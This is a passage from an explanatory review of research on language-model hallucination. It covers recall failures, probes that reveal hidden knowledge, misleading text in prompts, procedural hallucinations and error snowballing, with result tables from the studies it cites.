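Filler never helped as much as real thinking, so the content of the thinking matters too. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the model the rest as a list with thinking switched off. The list worked better than filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With a list of the first nine kings in the prompt, it correctly named Birendra. The list probably helps because, like the opening of a Wikipedia article,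 it supplies text that usually surrounds the fact.

The model writes this supporting text itself, so the text can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-equipped model to check the facts in the thinking behind each answer. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but some of it remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

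Training may improve how models use thinking to recall stored facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that models trained to think do not, by default, reason as well as they could on recall questions. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can teach them to recall more of the facts they have stored.

### Knowledge that shows only inside the model

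For some facts, asking again and again doesn't help. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured knowledge by whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The scores can come from the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability that it generates an answer or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They can also come from a probe, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher K than any score based on visible behaviour.

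One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The candidates were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the right answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

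The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best score from visible behaviour, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

This limits how much a model can gain by choosing among its own answers. When the probe picked the best of 1,000 attempts, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

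Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier used a probe to choose among a model's 30 answers to each trivia question. The probe helped little when the model was mostly right. When the model usually gave a wrong answer, or gave several different answers, the probe raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions.

But a probe is an extra component that needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so its success doesn't mean that a model could find the same errors by rereading its answer. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of task rarely beat simple measures of output probability on another, although it carried over somewhat between tasks that needed similar skills.

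Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, question whether such signals reflect truth at all. They argue that the signals mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations. In their example, a strong learned link between Barack Obama and Chicago gives a right answer to a question about where Obama studied and a wrong answer to one about where he was born.

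Researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than right answers did on average, they classed it as an associated error. In Llama 3 8B, these made up 16% of the errors. Detectors based on internal signals or confidence scored 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After being trained to decline, the model refused on 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the associated ones.

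Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, rising from 1% of answers in the least popular group to 14% in the most popular. Someone who doubts a model only when the subject is obscure would therefore miss them.

These results don't refute the evidence for hidden knowledge. The probe in *Inside-Out* compares rival answers to the same question, which is easier than judging single answers to many different questions, and in the Volvo case it overcame this kind of association. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) partly reconciles the findings. It reports that the internal signal of truth depends mainly on information passing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and mainly on patterns in the answer itself when it doesn't. A detector might therefore perform well on one kind of error and badly on the other.

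### When a strong association beats a known fact

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a test of competing associations called TRAPQA, described in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives two names and a description that broadly fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one out. In the paper's illustration, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer Einstein because it has learned a strong link between Einstein and relativity.

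Given only the names, the models chose wrongly on 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions, depending on the model and how much reasoning it used. When the prompt also contained both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the two scientists when given the relevant facts.

To find out whether the models had those facts already, Hu and colleagues asked two separate questions for each pair. One tested the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist, and the other tested whether the right scientist fitted the description. Three of the eight settings show the range of results:

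| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both separate answers were right | Share of wrong choices with both separate answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no thinking | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

Across all eight settings, the model answered both separate questions correctly for between 36% and 80% of its wrong choices. It got both wrong in at most 5.5% of cases. Missing knowledge still mattered, since GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong 37% of the time when it had failed at least one separate question. Some right answers to the separate questions may have been lucky guesses.

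More thinking cut Claude's errors from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. It barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with it. Gemini had the fewest errors, but Hu and colleagues used it to write the questions, so its lead may not mean much.

They explain the errors with a model of competing paths. Each path joins a cue in the prompt, k, to a relation or task that the cue brings up, t. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is a weighted sum over all the paths:

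P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Let the right path lead to the answer y* and a tempting shortcut lead to yₛ. Write π for how common each path is in the training data. Under their assumptions, approximately:

P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≥ [π(shortcut) / π(right)] × [P(yₛ | z; shortcut) / P(y* | z; right)]

If the shortcut is much more common in training, the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. The derivation assumes that only these two paths matter, that each leads almost only to its own answer, and that the shortcut gives its answer at least as high a probability as the right path gives its own. It also assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the paths.

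The result depends mostly on that last assumption. The decisive clue is in the prompt, but the derivation gives it no influence over which path wins, so the more common path wins. Hu and colleagues also describe a weaker version in which the clue can shift the odds by a limited amount. If the shortcut were 20 times as common as the right path and the clue favoured the right path by a factor of five, the shortcut would still win by four to one. If the clue favoured the right path by a factor of 50, the right path would win. The theory therefore doesn't predict when a model will fail unless one can measure both how common the shortcut is and how strong the clue is.

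Hu and colleagues measured neither, because the companies don't disclose their training data. They tested a simpler idea, that models prefer the more famous name, and found the opposite. Claude with low thinking was wrong on 17.4% of the questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and on 34.2% of the rest. They suggest that the competing link is more specific, between a person and an attribute such as an award or institution. The separate questions are good evidence that models fail to use facts they can state, but the test doesn't show whether training frequency is the cause.

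A second part of TRAPQA has 500 questions about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Each prompt includes the relevant facts. Error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. These errors are failures to use information in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about recall.

### Why recall failure fits neither account

The experiments support the earlier point that recall failure fits neither account neatly. The facts are in the weights, so they aren't missing. A plain question about Nepal's tenth king also contains nothing misleading, and the model learned to link Einstein with relativity in training, not from the prompt. Whether the model recalls a fact depends on which end of the fact the question starts from, how much related text comes with it, and whether it asks for the fact alone or as part of a comparison.

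Recall failures can also mislead someone trying to tell the two accounts apart. If a user repeats the question in a new session, the model will often be wrong again, just as it would be if it had never learned the fact. If the user lets it think, or first asks it to list what it knows about the subject, it may give the right answer without any outside information. Thinking is therefore a sensible step before a search, but it can't replace one. GPT-5 had stored 12% of the WikiProfile facts that it still could not recall after thinking, and for those a user would still need a document.

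## When text in the prompt leads a model away from what it knows

To test whether context causes hallucinations, researchers collect questions that a model can answer, add text to the prompt, and count how many answers become wrong. Simhi and colleagues did this with three open models released in 2024: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

Simhi and colleagues started with 30,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Under the six-answer test described earlier, a question counted as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none were. The model produced one answer with greedy decoding and five with sampling, each after a prompt with three correct worked examples. In a check on 1,000 questions, about 5% fell between known and unknown, and the study leaves such questions out. The labels changed little when the researchers varied the number of samples,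 the randomness, the answer length and the worked examples, and agreed for 92–94% of questions on average.

They then asked the known questions again in four settings. The first and mildest added an instruction to be truthful and exact. In the second, a character such as a nervous grandmother or a bartender asked for help with very hard questions. The third was a misspelled story about two students taking a test, in which the weaker student has to answer and needs only half marks to pass. The fourth included three worked examples with false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. The table gives the range of error rates across the three models.

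| Added text | Errors on known TriviaQA questions | Errors on known Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be truthful | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Character asking for help | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Story about a weak student | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three wrong examples | 11–18% | 16–24% |

Even the instruction to be truthful produced some errors. Mistral had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but after this instruction it answered Pacific Ocean. Nothing in the prompt pointed toward the wrong ocean, so such errors are weak evidence for the context account and look more like recall failures. Kim and colleagues use the term "semantic illusion" for errors of this kind, which are corrected when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Some may not be errors at all, because answers were limited to five tokens and had to contain the reference answer exactly, so a correct answer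 in other words counted as wrong.

The prompts with wrong examples are better evidence. They have the same format as the original prompts but give false answers instead of true ones, and they produced 1.3 to 4 times as many errors as the instruction to be truthful. *HACK* (2025) extends the approach to more kinds of prompt, including ones that annotators rated as neutral.

Most errors were still on questions the models couldn't answer in the first place. If we count every unknown question as an error, the published totals imply that known questions made up 4–10% of all errors after the instruction to be truthful and 7–27% after the wrong examples. The share of errors that don't come from missing knowledge could be higher, because a question also counted as unknown if the model had stored the fact but failed to recall it in six attempts.

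### What an instruction to be accurate repairs

Simhi and colleagues then added their repair instruction, which told the model to be factual and precise despite any problems in the text. For each combination of model, question set and setting, they tested the instruction on 500 errors where the model knew the answer and 500 where it didn't.

| Added text | Errors repaired, known questions | Errors repaired, unknown questions |
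|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be truthful | 17–34% | 2% |
| Character asking for help | 21–35% | 2–3% |
| Story about a weak student | 17–28% | 1–2% |
| Three wrong examples | 9–51% | 1–3% |

This is what the two accounts predict. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few repairs on unknown questions to mistakes in the sorting.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The top of the range comes from Mistral, which corrected about half of its errors after wrong examples, while the other two models corrected 9–21%. With a slightly different repair sentence, Mistral's figure fell to 16–18%, and the range for all known questions became 8–26%. Simhi and colleagues' claim that the exact phrasing isn't crucial holds for the gap between known and unknown questions, but not for how many errors the instruction repairs.

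Sorting the questions into known and unknown also guarantees part of the gap. The model already answers known questions correctly with an ordinary prompt, so almost any change to a bad prompt might restore the answer, while it has already failed each unknown question six times. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead of the instruction would show how much of the repair depends on what the instruction means.

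In nearly every case, most of the errors on known questions remained. The instruction left the misleading text in the prompt. Removing that text and using the ordinary prompt with greedy decoding would have fixed all of these errors, because a question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly that way.

### Detecting the cause from inside the model

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether they could identify the cause of an error from a model's internal activity. They trained a simple linear classifier on the activity at the last token of each answer to sort answers into three groups: right answers, wrong answers to known questions, and wrong answers to unknown questions. Guessing would score 33%. The classifier scored 60–70% when the prompt contained wrong examples and about 50% in the other settings. When it only had to tell the two kinds of error apart, its accuracy sometimes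 came close to 80%.

These scores show that the internal activity carries some information about the cause, but a system that relied on this classifier would often choose the wrong remedy. Another version used the activity at the end of the question, before the model had answered, and predicted with some success which questions the model would get wrong despite knowing the answer.

A detector built for one model may not work for another. Of the questions that two models both knew the answer to and at least one got wrong, both got only about 10–36% wrong. Classifiers trained on a model's own errors did better than those trained on a general list of true and false answers.

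### A false sentence in a longer text

The wrong examples in that study were about other subjects, whereas Sadi and colleagues put a false answer to the question itself in the prompt. They tested whether the effect depends on how a model combines information from earlier text. Most language models use attention, which lets them draw directly on any earlier token. State-space models instead keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and update it with each token. Sadi and colleagues compared five pairs of models, all trained on the same text. Each pair had one attention model (Pythia) and one state-space model (Mamba) of similar size.

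The test covers 111 facts: 56 national capitals, with the rest about currencies, chemical symbols, authors, painters and planets. Each model first answered without a passage. It then received a passage of 9 or 31 lines that contained one false statement, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", among unrelated true ones. Two worked examples showed the model that it should answer only from the passage. The table gives the results for the 31-line passages.

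| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeats the falsehood | Mamba repeats the falsehood | Pythia gives the true answer | Mamba gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% | 2.1% | 20.1% |
| 1B / 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% | 2.1% | 21.0% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% | 3.3% | 67.6% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% | 4.2% | 21.6% |

The gap remained when Sadi and colleagues looked only at facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without the passage, so the Mamba models' greater knowledge of the facts doesn't fully explain why they resisted more. In the largest pair, Pythia repeated 95% of the falsehoods about these facts and Mamba repeated 75%. The researchers also tested four attention models from other families. Every attention model with at least 410 million parameters repeated at least 93% of the falsehoods about facts it had answered correctly.

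The Mamba models might also have resisted the false line because they failed to read it. To check, Sadi and colleagues gave the models passages that stated the truth about facts they didn't know. Mamba-790M then answered correctly on 14 of 14 facts and Mamba-2.8B on 7 of 8, but Mamba-370M did so on only 43 of 57 and Mamba-1.4B, which belongs to the pair with the largest gap, on only 4 of 6. The smallest pair, left out of the table, often couldn't find the line. Mamba also repeated the falsehood less often when it was in the middle of the passage (47%) than at the start (60%) or the end (64%). These results suggest that Mamba sometimes missed the line, which may explain some of its apparent resistance.

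False statements in the prompt were less likely to override strongly learned facts. Mamba repeated about 35% of the false claims about who wrote well-known books, compared with 67% of those about capitals. Pythia's rate was also lowest for authorship, but it still repeated 83% of those claims.

These figures measure how completely a passage can displace stored knowledge in models of this type. They aren't hallucination rates, because the prompt told the models to answer only from the passage, so a model that said "Sydney" was following instructions. All the models were base models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Sadi and colleagues leave open whether instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, would change the result.

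### What instruction-tuned models do

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The prompts didn't tell the model to rely on the text. Some stated a falsehood in one short sentence, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then began the same sentence again for the model to finish. The base models finished it with the falsehood in 65–87% of cases, and the tuned models in 22–37%.

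Other prompts added invented evidence, such as Messi's career in the American basketball league. With these prompts, the base models followed the falsehood in 98–100% of cases and the instruction-tuned models in 88–99%. Instruction tuning therefore protected the models well when the prompt only stated a falsehood, but very little when it added supporting detail.

Pandere and colleagues also identified attention heads (units that carry information from earlier tokens) that favour the answer in the prompt. Suppressing the five most important heads in each base model cut the share of falsehoods it followed by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network made almost no difference. Mostly the same heads mattered after instruction tuning, but the tuned models gave more weight to stored answers. This is causal evidence that the prompt and stored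 knowledge compete inside the model. However, the set of facts was narrow, mostly about which sport an athlete plays, and the tuned models received plain text without their usual chat format.

The wording of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. They tested each model only on facts for which it had accepted the true answer and rejected the false one in two yes-or-no questions. Across 16 models, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were more persuasive than average. Hedged claims, questions and reports of what someone else believes were less persuasive. Larger Llama and Gemma models were persuaded less than smaller ones. Most tuned models were also persuaded less than their base versions, but the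 tuned Qwen3-8B was persuaded about 18 percentage points more.

The persuasive forms included suppositions such as "Suppose London is the capital of France". A model that then says London is the capital may be following the supposition, so this test too counts some reasonable answers as failures.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested larger and more recent models on 450 PopQA questions using three prompts. The first put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, directly before the question. In the second, the model answered the question first, and the user then replied that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. The third, run on 100 of the questions, warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows the share of answers that followed the falsehood for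 the most popular third of subjects, which the models were most likely to know about.

| Model | False sentence before the question | False sentence after the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 27.3% |

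The last column is based on only 33 questions. DeepSeek's low figure in the middle column makes it look more resistant than it is, because in about a quarter of its replies in that version, across all levels of popularity, it gave neither its own answer nor the false one.

Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40–62% of the 450 questions correctly, so many of the switches to the false answer may have replaced one wrong answer with another rather than overridden knowledge. A stricter comparison uses only questions the model had originally answered correctly. When another version of the test quoted that correct answer and gave the false sentence in the same message, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98% of the time, Gemini 96%, Claude 93%, DeepSeek 78% and Llama 57%.

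Even so, the models hadn't lost access to the fact. When instructed to use their own knowledge, three of the five almost stopped following the falsehood. They had probably treated the sentence as the source the user wanted them to use, which is sensible when someone supplies a statement and then asks about it. *Task Matters* (2025) also finds that conflicting text does substantial harm when a task relies on stored knowledge and little when it doesn't.

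These results don't show whether current models are easier to mislead than the small tuned models in *Rewired or Gated?*, which rejected most bare falsehoods, because the tests differed in both task and subject. The small models were completing a sentence, mostly about famous athletes, while the current models were answering a user's question, mostly about films, books and other creative works.

The experiments also don't show that a model should rely less on the prompt. A model that ignores a false sentence may ignore a true correction for the same reason, and Pandere and colleagues warn that tuned models may discount a genuine update if it is too brief. Telling a model to use its own knowledge helps only if the text is wrong and the model has learned the relevant fact. If it never learned the fact, the instruction leaves it to guess, even when a document in the prompt gives the right answer.

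### When the right answer is already in the prompt

A model can also give a wrong answer when the prompt contains the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) calls this a procedural hallucination. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asks for the value of KEY1. In a harder task, the prompt gives a single key several values in turn and asks for the first. The filler in the main tests also repeats a wrong value 12 times. The model chooses among about 50 words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

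Qwen2.5-3B was almost always right on the two-key task with 128 tokens of filler. With 256 tokens it was right 11% of the time, and with 1,024 it was always wrong. At 256 tokens, it chose a wrong value from the list in about two-thirds of its errors, and in the rest its output wasn't one of the possible values.

To find out whether the right value had reached the end of the network, Karim and colleagues trained a probe on the model's final layer. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe identified the right value in 74% of the cases where the model chose a wrong one. They describe the problem as a low value of

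η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the right value, H is the model's internal state just before it answers, and Y is the candidate the model ranks highest. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's choice reflects all the information its internal state holds about the right value when η is 1, and almost none of it when η is near 0.

The 74% result is also the most favourable. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right value for only 39% of the model's wrong choices, and for 12% on the harder task. A simple probe can miss information that is there, but at longer distances the model may no longer hold the value.

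Karim and colleagues then repeated the right value every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen's score rose from 0 to 399 out of 400 on the two-key task and from 0% to 76% on the harder task. But with 2,048 tokens of filler on the harder task, the score of a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose only from 0% to 0.3%, because the model had stopped answering with any of the possible values.

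Reminders fix the problem only if whoever writes them already knows which value is right. They might help partly by repeating the format of the answer. Karim and colleagues designed controls with irrelevant and false reminders to test this, but report results only for correct reminders. The problem also varies a lot between models. A tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters answered 99.8% of the two-key questions correctly at 1,024 tokens without reminders. On a more natural task that asked about written notes, reminders at 2,048 tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 43% to 60%.

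Procedural hallucinations resemble the errors Hu and colleagues found on everyday questions such as the car wash question. More stored knowledge wouldn't have helped with either, and a search would at best return information already in the prompt.

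## How one wrong statement in an answer leads to more

A model's own earlier statements can also mislead it. Asked whether 9,677 is a prime number, GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. But 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly said no. They call it snowballing when a model makes further false claims to fit a mistake already in its answer.

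An error can shape later claims even when the model knows nothing about the subject, as with the invented chemist Edda Korvald. A different statement in its place would have led to different claims afterwards. The error suppresses a truth only if the model could, in another context, have recognised those later claims as false.

### How the first word commits the model

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing on questions with two properties. The first is that the model answers before explaining, as English speakers usually do with yes-or-no questions. In their tests, 96% of GPT-4's answers and 98% of ChatGPT's began with "Yes" or "No".

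The second property is that the question needs more computation than the model can do before that token. A transformer, the design behind most language models, runs the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, so it can do many steps in parallel but only a limited number one after another. Finding out whether a series of flights connects two cities normally means following one flight, then another from where it lands, and so on. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal which implies that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer can't solve this problem in general within a single token. The theorem applies only to maps above a certain size, so it doesn't prove that a map of 14 cities is too hard.

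The first token is therefore often a guess. Once that guess is in the context, the model writes an explanation to fit it. Text that begins "No, 9,677 is not prime" usually goes on to give factors, so the model writes two numbers that look like factors. Training may make this worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training data contains few answers that reverse themselves halfway, because people correct their drafts before publishing them.

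After giving a wrong answer, a model can make another false claim to support it. Asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale. It correctly added that Hale had graduated from Bowdoin College, but then claimed that he had later studied at Pennsylvania's law school. In a new session, it said that his alma mater was Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania.

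A model can also commit to an answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) told five small instruction-tuned models to reason first and then choose between two answers. On three of the four tasks, a probe could usually predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before the reasoning began. The exception was logical deduction, where reasoning helped most.

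They then pushed that activity toward the opposite answer while the model wrote. The answer often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes changed to support it. When they pushed one model toward calling a sentence about sport plausible, it stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from it. This is causal evidence that a model can fit its explanation to an answer it was already likely to give. But the push was artificial and continued while the model gave its final answer, and it had little success in the one reasoning model they tried.

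### Exposure bias

Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause of snowballing is exposure bias, the mismatch described earlier between training on real text and generating from the model's own output. In symbols, with x for real tokens and y for generated ones:

Training: P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Use: P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A model trained this way gets a lot of practice at continuing correct text and very little at recovering from its own mistakes.

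Some of the evidence comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on other material, including the Koran. One verse tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. A model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." The first two words fit the verse, but the rest resembles a warning from a medicine leaflet.

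Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the model gave each token in correct translations and in random sentences of the same length. The probabilities were clearly higher for the correct translations only in the first few tokens. A translation that began wrongly could therefore continue with tokens almost as probable as those of a correct one. Further training on the model's own translations, each scored as a whole, reduced the share of hallucinated translations from 35% to 29% in one version and from 33% to 26% in another. Most of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias was at most part of the cause.

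Other researchers doubt that the effect is large. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested it by having a model trained on Wikipedia articles continue either real text or text it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better. On a standard score that counts word sequences shared with real articles, the difference was less than 1%, and it did not grow as the opening text lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. But *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) concludes that exposure bias does make errors accumulate, and that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this.

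The result from He and colleagues is compatible with snowballing, because their score doesn't measure whether a biography is true, only whether it matches the style. A model may recover its fluency after a bad start and still keep stating falsehoods.

### Three sets of 500 questions

To test for snowballing, Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. They designed each set so that a wrong answer would require a false claim that is easy to check.

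- **Primes:** Is this number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? It always is, so a wrong answer needs false factors.
- **Senators:** Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? None did, so a wrong answer needs a name.
- **Flights:** Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can one get from this city to that one? One never can, so a wrong answer needs a flight that doesn't exist.

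After each wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claim and asked the same model about it in a new session. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in spring 2023. For the version published in 2024, they added Llama 2 70B and reran the two OpenAI models. The table gives the share of questions each model got wrong and the share of the resulting false claims it then rejected.

| Model | Primes: wrong | Primes: rejected | Senators: wrong | Senators: rejected | Flights: wrong | Flights: rejected |
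|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 68% | 37% | 31% | 64% | 82% | 97% |
| ChatGPT, March 2024 | 95% | 99% | 74% | 77% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 75% | 93% | 87% | 74% | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 99% | 97% | 53% | 90% | 76% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 87% | 53% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Averaged over the three question sets, ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly in 2023 and GPT-4 only 17%. In a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, GPT-4 87% and Llama 2 94%. The 67% is slightly too high because it uses 68.6% for senators, while the published count of 98 out of 153 is 64%.

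Zhang and colleagues don't count a false claim as snowballed if the model repeats it when prompted separately. GPT-4 generated the false claim that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, and generated it again in a new session. That error may be unrelated to the "yes" before it.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question encourages the model to reason before it gives a verdict. With this prompt, ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. Both models answered every senator question correctly. Llama 2's average error rate stayed at 67%.

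The prompt made snowballing rarer in the OpenAI models but did not eliminate it. GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and in 55 of them it rejected its own supporting claim when asked about it separately. A false step in the reasoning can lead to further false steps, just as a false verdict can.

The prompt also helped much less when each question combined three problems, such as which of three states had ever had a senator from a given university. ChatGPT got 60% of these wrong and GPT-4 57%. Zhang and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had again committed to verdicts too early.

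Changing the decoding rule didn't help either. Sampling with more randomness left the error rates about the same. Beam search keeps several candidate answers going at once, so one that looked less likely at the start can still be chosen if its continuation scores well. With ten candidates, Llama 2 made 1,000 errors on the 1,500 original questions, the same number as with greedy decoding. Some models now think before they answer without being prompted to, so the error rates from 2023 are a poor guide to how those models would do on the same questions.

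### Whether a rejection shows knowledge

The argument that the models "knew" better depends on the rejections, and the correct reply to a question about a false claim was always "no". A model that tended to say "no" would therefore seem to know more than it did. Suppose a model recognises a share k of its false claims and says "no" to a share b of the others anyway. The rejection rate r is then:

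r = k + (1 − k) × b, so k = (r − b) / (1 − b)

GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims, but some of those rejections may have been guesses. If it said "no" half the time when it didn't know, it recognised 74% of the claims as false, but if it said "no" 80% of the time, it recognised only 35%.

There is good reason to suspect such a bias on questions about numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* re-examines a study that tested these models only on primes. It added 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "not prime". ChatGPT changed in the opposite direction.

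The figures for ChatGPT in the table look like another change of this kind. Between 2023 and March 2024, its errors on primes rose from 68% to 95%, while its rejections of false factors rose from 37% to 99%. A model that answered "no" to every question about numbers would reach 100% on both measures. The success of step-by-step prompting on primes may have a similar explanation, because a model that switched to always guessing "prime" would appear to do the arithmetic correctly. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* quotes a GPT-4 answer that lists the divisors to try and then declares the number prime without doing any division.

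A general tendency to say "no" can't explain the senator and flight results, because the original wrong answer to those questions was "yes". In the Hale example, GPT-4 also correctly answered "yes" when asked whether he had represented New Hampshire. The models could still have been biased toward "no" only on checking questions. Mixing in true claims, such as that 9,685 is divisible by 13 or that a listed flight exists, could test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a control.

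Of the three sets, only the senator questions test facts stored in the weights, because finding a factor is a calculation and the flights are listed in the prompt. On the senator questions, the models rejected between 64% and 97% of their false claims, which is fairly good evidence that they could recognise many of the false facts they had just stated.

This result is weaker evidence that the opening "yes" caused those statements, because the check is also an easier question. The original question gives a state and a college, so the model has to search through many senators, while the check names the person. As with the reversed questions in WikiProfile, a model may recall a fact when asked in one direction but not in the other. To test the cause directly, researchers have to change the first error and see what the model writes next.

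### Replacing the first error

Sadi and colleagues ran such a test in the second part of their 2026 study. They put 200 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions to three instruction-tuned models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. They kept 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it, 72 of them from ALLaM, the smallest model.

For one question, the researchers asked GPT-OSS who developed Japan's first arc lamp. It named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had demonstrated the lamp. The researchers cut the answer off at the wrong name, replaced the name with the right one, Ichisuke Fujioka, and let the model continue. In a separate run, they used a different wrong name, Shoichi Tanaka. They also asked the question once more on its own. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that a reference contradicted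 or failed to support.

With the true fact in place, the share of answers with at least one later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75.

But the false replacement worked about as well as the true one. In 97 cases the model continued the answer after both replacements instead of refusing. In these cases, the continuation contained an error 45% of the time after the true fact and 39% of the time after the false one, a difference small enough to be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from 18 percentage points in favour of the falsehood to 5 points in favour of the truth, so the truth is unlikely to have had a large advantage. When the models answered the question on its own, they were right on only 2 of the 111 items.

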